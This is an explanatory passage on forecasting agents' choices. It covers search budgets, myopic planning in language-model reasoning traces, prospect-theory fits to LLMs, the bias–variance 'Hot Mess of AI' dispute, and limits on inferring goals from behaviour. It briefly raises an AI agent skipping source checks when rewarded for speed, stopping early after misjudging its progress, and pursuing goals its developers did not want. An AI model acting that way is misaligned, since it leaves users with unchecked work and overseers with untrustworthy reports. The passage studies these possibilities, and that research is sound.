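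The second setting was a language game between people. A speaker saw three colours and described one, and a listener had to pick it out. A speaker who anticipates the listener might call a purplish colour "blue" if another of the three is a clearer purple. The budget is the number of steps of such reasoning. The models had to identify the intended colour from the description. With separate budgets for players of different skill, the budget model was right 84.0 per cent of the time and the softmax version 83.9 per cent. With separate budgets for easy and hard rounds of the game, the budget model was right 82.7 per cent of the time and softmax 83.5 per cent. Taking the words literally gave 83.3 per cent.

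In the third setting, the model predicted people's chess moves, and the budget was the number of positions explored. It predicted 44.17 per cent of moves correctly when it fitted separate budgets to players of different strength. A competing model that fixed the amount of search, and instead fitted how far players relied on the moves people usually make, reached 43.77 per cent. Using those usual moves with no search gave 42.06 per cent.

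The gains in accuracy on human data are small. The estimated search budgets are more informative, because they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. A softmax model has no parameter for the amount of search, so a forecaster cannot use it directly to predict what an agent will do with more time to think.

### Search trees in four-in-a-row

Researchers have to infer a person's search from their choices. Many language models write out their reasoning, so researchers can compare the search in that reasoning with the model's choice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, did this for four-in-a-row, where two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a board of four rows and nine columns. The first to get four in a line wins.

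Twenty-seven models played a tournament of 1,404 games. Complete reasoning was available for 14 of them, which produced 9,696 traces. GPT-5 converted each trace into a search tree, with the model's candidate moves at the first level, the opponent's possible replies at the second, and so on. A person also converted 140 of the traces, and those trees had an average similarity of 0.956 to GPT-5's, where 1 means identical.

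The researchers then predicted each move from its tree. They scored positions with a heuristic that rewards central pieces and unblocked lines of two, three or four, and compared four ways of using the scores:

- The full-tree rule scores the positions at the ends of the tree and passes the values back up, assuming that each side makes its best move.
- The myopic rule scores only the position immediately after each candidate move.
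- The discount rule gives a position the value (1 − g) × its own score + g × the value passed up from below. At g = 0 it is the myopic rule, and at g = 1 it is the full-tree rule.
- The no-tree rule ignores the trace and scores every legal move.

In each case, a softmax rule turned the values into probabilities, so the comparison changes how the options are valued but keeps the same form of choice rule.

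The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. When the two rules predicted different moves, the myopic rule was right on 1,236 turns and the full-tree rule on 512. The fitted g was close to zero for every model. The no-tree rule did worse than the rules that used the tree, so the candidates listed in a trace help predict the move, but the lookahead beneath them does not.

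"Myopic" has a milder meaning here than in the running example. The heuristic counts the opponent's lines as well as the player's own, so a model can detect a threat without searching the moves that follow. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more games, as did models that considered more candidate moves. Searching deeper made no significant difference once the number of candidates was taken into account.

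To test whether the traces affected the moves, Chen and colleagues edited the traces of three models and had each model choose again from the edited text. They always removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision. Removing those paragraphs alone changed at most 2.1 per cent of moves.

| Further edit to the trace | Moves that changed, in the three models |
|---|---|
| Remove everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
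| Remove everything about the most-discussed rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Remove the chosen move's analysis, then restore the paragraphs on the move itself | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| Also restore the paragraphs on the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

What a model had written about its chosen move clearly affected its choice, but nearly all the effect came from the shallow part. The deeper analysis may still have influenced the choice indirectly, because a restored paragraph that calls a move strong may state a verdict the model reached by looking further ahead. The experiment therefore shows only that the model doesn't need to reread its deep analysis when it chooses.

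People seem to play the game differently from the language models. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated in 2023 that human players look four to six moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and that experts look further than beginners. Their tree-search model also predicted human moves better than a myopic one. The language models' traces reached an average maximum depth of 1.78 moves, ranging from 1.00 to 3.48 across models. The two sets of depths are not strictly comparable, because van Opheusden and colleagues inferred the human searches from the moves, while Chen and colleagues read the models' searches from text.

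The main result passed most of the checks. When the researchers generated artificial choices from each rule, the fitting procedure identified the right rule for 12 of the 13 models, and the exception had the least data. With a more general set of board features, the myopic rule still beat the full-tree rule for every model, but g rose above zero for three models, reaching 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. Deeper search may therefore have some influence on those three.

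The study covers a single game, and the models whose reasoning it could analyse date from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 played in the tournament, but their reasoning could not be analysed because their developers release only summaries of it. Chen and colleagues also point out that ignoring deep lookahead may be sensible for a model that often misjudges positions several moves ahead. If so, the short-sightedness might disappear in a game the model can simulate reliably.

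### Newer models and longer tasks

Later models can act on deep reasoning in at least some games. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B on games in which each depth of reasoning leads to a different action. In one game, five players in a ring each choose a number from 1 to 20 and earn bonuses when it is at set distances from their neighbours' numbers. Successive best replies run 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, so a model cannot find the answer by repeatedly subtracting three.

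In the ring game, when the prompt described how deeply the opponents reasoned, the depth of the models' written reasoning closely matched the depth of their actions, at every level up to ten. In four-in-a-row, by contrast, the deeper written reasoning had little bearing on the move. But the ring game requires only a single chain of best replies, whereas a board game requires comparing many branches. The prompt also determined how far to reason, so the result shows what the models can do on request. When they had to infer the opponent's depth from 30 past moves, their accuracy fell sharply.

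A model can also write out a flawed search and still make the right move. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on a game like noughts and crosses. In one trace, the model misdescribes the board, then writes out a plan to force a win and makes the best possible move. In another, it miscounts the pieces and empty squares and again plays perfectly. These are only two examples, but they suggest that training can teach a model good moves without a sound search, much as a good heuristic makes up for a shallow search. A forecaster who judged the model's skill by its written plans would underestimate how well it plays.

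Language models can search only a few steps ahead without writing anything down. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu (2026) had models find paths through networks within the single round of computation that produces one token. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to plan five steps ahead after training on the task, and GPT-5.4 planned seven steps ahead with a few examples in the prompt. An agent that has to name its action immediately may therefore have a much shorter planning horizon than the same model when it can write out its reasoning first.

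On long tasks, agents fail in ways that resemble myopia but may have other causes. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) tested 17 leading models on computer tasks that took about an hour and a half per attempt. As of July 2026, the best model, Grok 4.5, passed 28.3 per cent, and the average was 6.4 per cent. Many attempts ran out of time after partial progress. In others, the agent stopped early because it had not properly checked whether it was finished, so it may have misjudged its progress rather than ignored the future.

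*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested planning more directly. Each agent ran a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. Costs came immediately, while the benefits of research, marketing and good service could take weeks to arrive. The strongest agents, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, looked ahead. They forecast their cash four weeks in advance much more accurately than three weaker models did, and they wrote contingency plans. One of Claude Fable 5's three runs ended in bankruptcy. Its best run finished with $12.6 million, less than the $15.8 million earned by a fixed set of rules that the researchers had tuned on the simulator.

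The researchers cut the simulation to 50 days, which should have helped the agents if limited foresight was their main problem. They told the agents to maximise their cash by the end, but none of those tested finished with more than it started with. This suggests that the agents also had trouble coordinating their decisions, although a company with no customers may need more than 50 days to recover its early costs. Memory may have played a part in the full simulation, where the agents' history was wiped every simulated week and only their file of notes remained.

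The program around the model also affected the results. When the researchers ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, two programs designed for software work, both models took far fewer steps per simulated day and earned less. A search budget estimated for a model in one program may therefore be wrong for the same model in another.

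## Biased valuation and errors that repeat

An agent can foresee every consequence of its options and still value them wrongly. If the misjudgement follows a rule, a forecaster who knows the rule can predict the resulting errors.

### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose between risky options. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) extended it to options with any number of outcomes. The theory replaces the amounts at stake with subjective values and the probabilities with decision weights.

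The value function treats each outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, such as what the person already has. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) lists the standard formulas, with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates:

value of gaining x = x^0.88

value of losing x = −2.25 × x^0.88

The exponent makes each extra dollar matter less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 measures loss aversion: a loss counts for more than twice as much as an equal gain. The weighting function turns a probability p into the weight

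w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c),

where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 1 per cent chance of a gain gets a weight of 5.5 per cent, a 50 per cent chance gets 42 per cent, and a 99 per cent chance gets 91 per cent.

Suppose an agent can have 45 for certain or take a 50 per cent chance of 100.

| How the agent values the options | Sure 45 | 50% chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 45 | 50 |
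| Value function, true probabilities | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Value function, decision weights | 28.5 | 24.2 |

The value function removes most of the gamble's advantage, and the weighting function then gives the sure sum the higher value. With β = 1, a softmax agent takes the sure sum 99 per cent of the time if it uses the values in the last row, and the gamble 99 per cent of the time if it uses the average payoffs.

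With losses, the preference reverses. A sure loss of 45 has a value of −64.1, and a 50 per cent chance of losing 100 has a value of −58.8, so the agent gambles even though it loses more on average. Many outcomes can be described as either a gain or a loss, depending on the reference point, so rewording a question can change the answer. Both patterns reverse when probabilities are small, so people tend to gamble on unlikely gains and avoid the risk of unlikely losses.

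Noise added to an ordinary valuation cannot produce some of these choices. Tversky and Kahneman offered 156 money managers a choice between $25,000 for certain and a bet on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. The bet paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was above 35. Sixty-eight per cent chose the certain sum. The second problem was the same except that neither option paid anything for a change below 30 points. This lowers both options' expected utility by the same amount, so a softmax rule over expected utilities predicts the same split as before, whatever β is and however the managers value money. But the share choosing the safer option fell to 23 per cent. Prospect theory can explain the fall, because it gives a small risk of getting nothing more weight when that risk makes a certain gain uncertain.

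### Which valuations fit language models

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) asked six open-weight models to choose between pairs of lotteries. They fitted a softmax rule with each of ten utility functions and measured how often each fit predicted held-out choices. The table gives the best function for each model when the two lotteries had different average payoffs.

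| Model | Best-fitting function | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Epstein–Zin | 93.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Constant relative risk aversion | 82.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before instruction training | Constant relative risk aversion | 74.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | Epstein–Zin | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before instruction training | Epstein–Zin | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Expo-power | 60.1% |

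Under constant relative risk aversion, multiplying all the stakes by the same factor does not change the agent's preference. The expo-power function lets relative risk aversion rise or fall with the stakes, and Epstein–Zin utility separates the agent's attitude to risk from its attitude to delay. None of the functions describes the DeepSeek model well when compared with a coin toss, which would predict half the choices.

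Wang and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models fit standard utility functions better than the other models. Most of the support comes from the two Llama models. For six of the seven functions reported, the two general-purpose Qwen models have the same accuracy to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. The DeepSeek model could write at most 50 tokens per answer, so its result is weak evidence of how it would choose after reasoning at length.

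The prospect-theory value function was never the best fit, but this tested only part of the theory. Every lottery offered only gains, so loss aversion could not affect the predictions, and the reported fits used true probabilities instead of decision weights. This reduced the model to essentially a power function. On the lotteries in the table, its accuracy was within one percentage point of the ordinary power function's wherever both fits succeeded.

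*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), a later study, gives prospect theory more support. Versions of the theory fitted best for eight of nine models, with prediction accuracies of 73 to 95 per cent. But loss aversion was weak, with estimates from 0.88 to 1.59, where 1 means that gains and losses count equally. The human figure is 2.25, and the difference changes the prediction for a bet with an even chance of winning 100 or losing 50. If the other parameters keep their human values, an agent refuses this bet when its loss aversion is above 1.7, so the human figure predicts refusal and all nine estimates for language models predict acceptance.

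The right valuation also depends on the kind of model. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 language models and 360 people on variations of three pairs of risky options. Leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose much like an agent that maximises its average payoff, with correlations of 0.86 or more. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlation was below 0.5. The conversational models' choices changed when the options were reordered (as in matching pennies), when the models were asked for an explanation, and when gains were replaced with losses, which affected them more than it affected people.

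The conversational models also chose very differently when they saw a list of past payoffs instead of stated probabilities, while most reasoning models changed less. Comparisons between related open-weight models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference between the two groups. No leading model resembled people closely, with the highest correlation at 0.42. These correlations may not hold for other gambles, because the study used only three basic pairs, chosen to bring out human departures from the average payoff.

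Developers can also train a valuation into a model. Wang and colleagues generated choices from prospect theory and trained their six models to prefer the chosen option to the rejected one. On new lotteries, the models chose the option the theory favoured 85 to 93 per cent of the time. Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt did not help. When the researchers trained a model the same way on other attitudes to risk, its answers about financial risks changed more than its answers about ethical, social or health risks. A bias measured with money may therefore poorly predict how an agent treats other risks.

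### Why repetition matters

A biased valuation produces repeated errors, which an average failure rate does not reveal. Suppose an agent fails 1 per cent of the time and a user runs one task 100 times. If each run fails independently, the chance of no failures is 0.99^100, or 37 per cent. But if the agent always fails on 1 per cent of tasks and never on the rest, the user will see either no failures or 100. The expected number of failures is one in both cases. The table adds a case in between.

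| How failures arise | Chance of no failures in 100 runs | Usual number otherwise | Chance of failing again after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run has a 1% risk | 37% | 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 2% of tasks fail half the time | 98% | About 50 | 50% |
| 1% of tasks always fail | 99% | 100 | 100% |

A user cannot distinguish these cases by running 100 different tasks once each, because the chance of seeing no failures is 37 per cent in all three. The user has to repeat tasks. If each task is run twice, both runs will fail on one task in 10,000 if failures are independent, and on one in 100 if the same tasks always fail.

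The last column also shows what a forecaster should learn from a failure. In the first case, one failure gives no information about the next run. In the other two, it is strong evidence that the agent handles the task badly.

### Drawing a whole policy at once

Laidlaw and Dragan built a model that learns from repeated errors in this way. It addresses the case of their commuter, whose four days on the second-best route left the softmax forecast unchanged. The model, called the Boltzmann policy distribution, assumes that the person draws a complete policy once and then follows it. The probability of a policy is

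P(policy) ∝ base(policy) × exp(β × J(policy)),

where J is the expected total reward from following the policy, and the base is its weight before rewards come into the calculation. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but a person who has drawn a bad one keeps it. The forecast averages over the policies that remain plausible:

P(next action | past actions) = Σ P(next action | policy) × P(policy | past actions), summed over policies.

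A simplified version of the commuter's problem shows how the updating works. The routes are worth 4, 5 and 1. Suppose there are only three policies, each of which takes a different route on 90 per cent of days and each of the other two on 5 per cent. The policies that mostly take the routes worth 5, 4 and 1 average 4.75, 3.9 and 1.35 a day. With equal base weights and β = 1, their initial probabilities are 68, 29 and 2 per cent.

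| Days already spent on the second-best route | Softmax forecast of that route | Forecast if the policy persists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 30% |
| 1 | 27% | 80% |
| 2 | 27% | 89% |
| 4 | 27% | 90% |

In the full model, a policy covers every situation the person might meet, so an action in one situation can change the forecast for another. There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes a situation and a set of random numbers and returns the probability of each action. Each set of numbers produces a different policy, and the training favours policies that earn high rewards and differ from one another. Training needs the rules and rewards of the task but no human data. The forecaster then updates the distribution over policies as the person acts.

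The researchers tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the ordinary softmax model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The Boltzmann policy distribution, updated within a single episode of about three minutes, did nearly as well as a model trained on other people's play in the same kitchen. Some of its advantage over the softmax model came from the players' habit of staying put, which they did in most of the recorded steps. When those steps were excluded, the softmax model improved but still did worst of the three.

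These tests used human players and a known goal. To apply the idea to a language-model agent, a forecaster must also decide how long a policy lasts. A habit learned in training can affect every run, but an approach the agent happened to choose early in one run may last only while the text recording that choice remains in its input. If the report-writing agent decides on its first report that checking a sample of sources is enough, the forecaster should raise the probability of B (check a sample) a lot for later reports in the same run, and by less for a new run.

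### How much of an AI system's error varies between runs

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far models' errors repeat when a model attempts the same question many times. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of its individual answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when the average answer is correct and all the error is scatter.

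When each result is a pass or a fail, a task that fails with probability e has a squared error of e, a bias² of e² and a variance of e × (1 − e). Error-incoherence, the total variance across tasks divided by the total squared error, is then the chance that a failure in one run does not recur in the next run of the same task. It is 0.99, 0.5 and 0 in the three cases in the table of failures.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired software, and responded to safety questions, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question or repair, and scored the repairs by which automatic tests the code passed.

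In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Such questions are usually harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at the median length, and error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

Error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the models had larger reasoning budgets. This weakens the case that the length of an attempt itself causes the inconsistency. An attempt may instead run long because the model is wavering between answers, which would explain both the length and the inconsistency.

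In experiments with o4-mini on science questions, averaging several answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged, as statistical theory predicts. Averaging is often impractical for agents because many actions cannot be undone and tried again.

Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. As Qwen3 models grew, their error-incoherence fell on easy general-knowledge questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest. The rise was noisy and did not appear in the Llama 3 family on the same questions. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that descends step by step to the minimum of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was inconsistent. In a small survey, people ranked more intelligent animals, organisations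 and AI models as less coherent, though the survey measured opinion rather than behaviour.

### The dispute over the measure

The paper argues that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics replied that error-incoherence poorly measures whether an agent pursues goals coherently. It measures the share of error that varies, regardless of how much error there is, so a model that almost never fails can score close to 1, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. An agent that randomises correctly in matching pennies would also look incoherent if the scorer accepted only one action.

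One author defended the measure as a description of the errors that remain. Developers work to reduce total error, the author argued, but do not directly control how it divides between bias and variance. An AI system that consistently pursued a goal its developers did not want would show up as bias. The author also accepted that the article announcing the paper had been careless. The revised version states that the measure describes the make-up of errors, not their frequency.

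Critics also said the paper overstated the effect of model size, since larger models were equally or less incoherent in most of the comparisons. The author answered that the overall result depends on how the experiments are weighted, and claimed only that greater intelligence does not reliably make errors more consistent. Hägele and colleagues now call the relationship between model size and incoherence "inconsistent", which fits the data better than a trend in either direction.

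Contrary to another objection, the main result does not follow trivially from the fact that models make more mistakes on harder tasks and mistakes vary. If failures are independent and every task has the same failure rate e, error-incoherence is 1 − e, which falls as the tasks get harder, so a rise needs some other explanation.

Question difficulty is a more serious problem. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for differences between questions, but one critic pointed out that a short argument may be able to support only one or two of the answers, while longer arguments can support more. The answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model answered it, and the comparison cannot rule this out. A forecaster can still use length as a warning that an answer may change on another run, even if length is not the cause.

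### When independent noise is a reasonable assumption

The formula 1 − e gives a test for pass-or-fail tasks. Suppose an agent's overall failure rate, e, is 30 per cent. If that rate applied independently to every task, error-incoherence would be 0.7. A measured value of 0.4 would mean that a failed task fails again 60 per cent of the time, twice as often as it would under independent noise. The forecaster therefore has to compare error-incoherence with the failure rate, because a high value alone does not justify assuming independent noise.

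The results support giving each long task its own probability of failure instead of predicting the same outcome on every run. They do not support using one probability for all tasks, or treating the steps within a run as independent, because each observation was a complete attempt and an early mistake can affect everything that follows. The results also do not specifically support the softmax rule, which makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, because every wrong answer to a multiple-choice question received the same score.

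For most of the multiple-choice questions, the researchers also changed the worked examples in the prompt between attempts, so a forecaster who could see the prompt might predict some of the measured variance.

All the tasks had clear targets, and Hägele and colleagues believe that none rewarded the wrong behaviour to any important degree. They worry that when training does reward the wrong behaviour, the resulting bias will make up most of the error as models improve. If developers reward the report-writing agent for speed and never penalise missing checks, a more capable version may skip the checks more consistently.

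## What observed choices can and cannot reveal

An analyst usually has to infer an agent's β, its values or how it plans from a record of its choices. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which finds the parameters that give the recorded choices the highest probability.

Suppose the report-writing agent follows the softmax rule, its options have their usual total values of 10, 9 and 4, and only β is unknown. A log of 100 reports shows A (check every source) 73 times, B (check a sample) 27 times and C (skip the checks) never. Analysts maximise the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns the product of the 100 probabilities into a sum:

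log-likelihood = β × (total value of the chosen options) − 100 × log(exp(10β) + exp(9β) + exp(4β)).

This increases with β as long as the agent's choices are worth more on average than the model predicts, and decreases once they are worth less. The best β therefore makes the predicted average equal the actual average, which is 9.73 per report. That gives β = 1.04, with a standard error of about 0.2.

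If one of the 73 As had been a C, the estimate would have been 0.83. A single report changes the estimate this much because the softmax rule gives serious mistakes a very low probability, so even one suggests a noisier agent.

### The scale of the values

Usually the analyst does not know the values either and has to estimate them from the same log. Suppose the agent chooses A nine times as often as B. Under the softmax rule, exp(β × gap) = 9, where the gap is the difference in value, so β × gap is about 2.2. The gap is then 2.2 if β is 1, and 22 if β is 0.1. Both combinations predict the same choices, so a longer log will not help decide between them.

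The relative sizes of the gaps in value between options do not depend on β. If the agent chooses A 9 times as often as B and 81 times as often as C, the gap between A and C is twice the gap between A and B. To find the absolute sizes, the analyst needs a known difference in value, such as a bonus worth 1 added to option B. If the odds of A over B then fell from 9 to 3.3, a factor of 2.7, β would be 1 and the original gap between A and B would be 2.2.

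So the same β cannot be used across different payoff scales. If a second task scores the same options at 100, 90 and 40 points, keeping β = 1 raises the predicted probability of choosing A from 73 to 99.995 per cent, even if the agent chooses as before. Tasks that pay in the same currency can still differ in scale, as the tenfold prizes in Foster's matching-pennies games showed.

Free values also make the model hard to test. If every option has its own free value, the softmax rule can reproduce any set of choice frequencies in a single situation, including those a tremble model would produce, so a perfect fit is no evidence for the rule. The model becomes testable only when the same values must fit choices in several situations.

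### Separating goals from planning

Suppose the agent now picks C on every report. At least four explanations fit:

| What the agent values | How it chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping the checks most | Takes the best option | Always C |
| The usual totals (10, 9, 4) | Looks only at immediate value | Always C |
| The usual totals (10, 9, 4) | Takes the worst option | Always C |
| Nothing | Skips the checks out of habit | Always C |

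*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* proves that this problem is general. Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns the observed policy. Watching the agent for longer would not help, since the proof already assumes the observer knows what the agent does in every situation in its environment.

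Choosing the simplest explanation does not settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any explanation that fits can be used to work out the agent's policy, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Some empty explanations are almost that short. In one, the agent has no goal and simply follows its policy. In another, each action the agent takes earns a reward of 1, every other action earns 0, and the agent maximises immediate reward. Under this second explanation, the report-writing agent skips the checks because it values whatever it does.

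Choosing the simplest explanation also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. An agent that wants good reports and pursues them competently behaves exactly like one that wants bad reports and does the reverse of what would produce them. The two explanations are about equally simple, because turning the first into the second takes only a minus sign in front of the reward function and another in the planner.

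These results depend on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the true explanation has a one-letter name. They hold for languages that can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, in short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the empty ones, because it must state how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and a reasonable account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The result about opposite goals does not depend on this conjecture.

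Every explanation that fits an agent's complete policy gives the same predictions in the same environment. Which explanation is correct therefore matters only to someone who wants to help the agent, change its behaviour or predict its choices in a new environment.

### What extra assumptions can add

An experiment can separate two of the explanations for the agent that always picks C. If a reviewer responds immediately, so the later value of each option arrives with the report, a short-sighted agent would switch to A, while an agent that likes skipping the checks would keep choosing C. But this test assumes that the agent's values and how it plans stay the same when the timing changes. Without that assumption, an analyst could explain a switch by saying that the agent likes skipping the checks only when reviews come late.

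Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and accept that people constantly rely on them. People often agree about what someone else wants, which suggests that they share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. The theorem does not establish how weak the assumptions can be.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn from data how an agent plans. They assumed that the agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. This alone does not rule out that the agent's goal is the opposite of the one inferred, so they also assumed either that the analyst knows the agent's goal in some of the tasks or that the agent is close to optimal.

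The learned planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward function and returned a policy. In the version with known goals, the researchers trained the network on 7,000 tasks whose rewards they knew, then searched for the rewards that best explained the agent's behaviour in 1,000 others. In the version without known goals, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the agent's behaviour.

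The agents were programs that moved around small grids. One of the six kinds was optimal, and the others had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Each kind had versions with and without softmax noise. The researchers planned optimally for the inferred rewards and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward the resulting plans earned. The table averages the results over the six kinds.

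| How the analyst modelled the agent's planning | Agents without noise | Agents with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed it was optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Assumed it was softmax | 75% | 85% |
| Learned it, with some goals known | 87% | 92% |
| Learned it, starting from an optimal planner | 87% | 86% |
| Learned it, with no such starting point | 3% | 3% |

Learning was the safer choice for an analyst who did not know whether the agent was noisy. But it did not help with the short-sighted agent without noise, the case most like an agent that always picks C. In that case, assuming optimality earned 82.8 per cent of the maximum, while the first two learning methods earned 81.0 and 82.6 per cent.

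The neural network also introduced errors. When the agent was optimal, the goals inferred with an exact planning program were accurate enough to earn 98 per cent of the maximum reward, compared with 87 per cent for the network that learned from known goals. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases, although the exact program did badly with most of the noisy agents in their results.

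The last row of the table shows that accurate predictions do not prove that a model has identified an agent's goal. The method with no special starting point recovered almost nothing of the agents' goals, yet it was the best at predicting their actions. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72 per cent of the optimal agent's actions and 63 per cent of the short-sighted agent's. The version that started from an optimal planner predicted 64 and 56 per cent.

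### Which errors a softmax fit tolerates

Most analysts assume the softmax rule rather than learn the planner, and hope the rule is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly when this assumption is safe, for environments with a finite number of situations and actions and an analyst with unlimited data. Its safety depends on what the analyst needs to recover.

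If we only need to know which policies are optimal, we can often use a softmax model even when the agent follows a different choice rule. The agent's rule must give every action some probability and give the highest probability to the actions that are best once all later consequences are counted. Trembles and probit noise both meet this condition. The short-sighted agent does not, because it most often skips the checks, which is the worst action. If we fit a softmax model to its choices, we will wrongly infer that skipping the checks is best.

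Sometimes the analyst also needs to know how all the other policies rank, for example because the best one is unavailable. A wrong value of β is the only error in the softmax rule that leaves this ranking correct. If the analyst assumes β = 0.5 when the true value is 1, all the estimated gaps in value are twice their real size, but the order of the policies doesn't change.

A tremble, which makes every mistake equally likely, shows what goes wrong when an agent's errors don't follow the softmax model. Suppose the agent chooses A 73 per cent of the time, and B and C 13.5 per cent each. A softmax fit with β = 1 puts A 1.7 units above the other two options and makes B and C equal. The fit correctly ranks A first, but it also implies that alternating between A and C is better on average than always choosing B. By the true values, alternating averages 7 and always choosing B averages 9.

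Assuming the agent is perfectly optimal is even worse, because that model tolerates no errors, even if the analyst wants to recover only the optimal policies.

The softmax rule is also not robust to a wrong discount on future rewards, or to a wrong account of what the agent's actions lead to. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that however small the mistake in the discount, the analyst cannot be sure of an error below 0.5, which they describe as very large. They measured error as the distance between two reward functions, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 2023 they had presumed that a slightly wrong discount would cause only a slight error.

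In the running example, suppose the agent counts later value at 99 per cent of its size, and the analyst assumes 100 per cent. To the agent, A is worth 3 + 0.99 × 7 = 9.93, B is worth 8.96 and C is worth 4.02. Its choices reveal the differences between these totals, but not how each total divides into immediate and later value. The analyst's model fits the choices equally well if A is worth 9.93 now and nothing later, or −990.07 now and 1,000 later. If the analyst settles on the second division and applies the true discount, A comes out at −0.07 and looks like the worst option. A smaller mistake in the discount needs larger offsetting amounts to have the same effect, but the agent's choices don't limit how large those amounts can be.

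In practice, a fitting method that favors small rewards would not produce −990.07 and 1,000. The problem can also disappear if the analyst knows something about the form of the rewards, for example that only one event in the environment earns a reward. The theorem rules out a guarantee for reward functions in general, but it does not imply that a typical fit will be badly wrong.

### How much harm a wrong model does

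In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured the harm in simulations. They built agents with several kinds of irrationality, including softmax noise, short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion, and recorded their behaviour in small random environments and in a driving task. They then used Bayes' rule to infer each agent's reward function and checked how much probability the inference assigned to the true one.

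When the analyst used the correct model of the agent, the kind of irrationality made fairly little difference to the results. Assuming the softmax rule for every agent gave much worse results, sometimes worse than ignoring the agent's behaviour and keeping the initial guess.

An agent on a grid may walk to a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond its planning horizon. An analyst who applies the softmax rule assumes that the agent considered both rewards, and so wrongly concludes that the distant one cannot be worth much more than the near one.

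An analyst who chose the right kind of irrationality but the wrong strength often still did much better than one who assumed the softmax rule. The same was true of an analyst who treated a limited planning horizon as a steep discount, or the reverse. So for an agent that may be short-sighted, a rough estimate of its horizon could be more useful than a precise estimate of β.

An irrational agent can reveal more about its goal than a rational one. In the driving task, the simulated driver had one of four possible reward functions. A driver that planned seven steps ahead merged into the next lane whichever reward function it had, so the inference did hardly better than a one-in-four guess. A driver that planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if it valued speed highly enough, and otherwise merged. In that case, the inference gave the true reward function a typical probability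 of about one half. Softmax noise can help in a similar way, because an agent that always picks A reveals nothing about how B compares with C. But these benefits depend on knowing how the agent goes wrong, which Chan and colleagues knew because they had written the agents.

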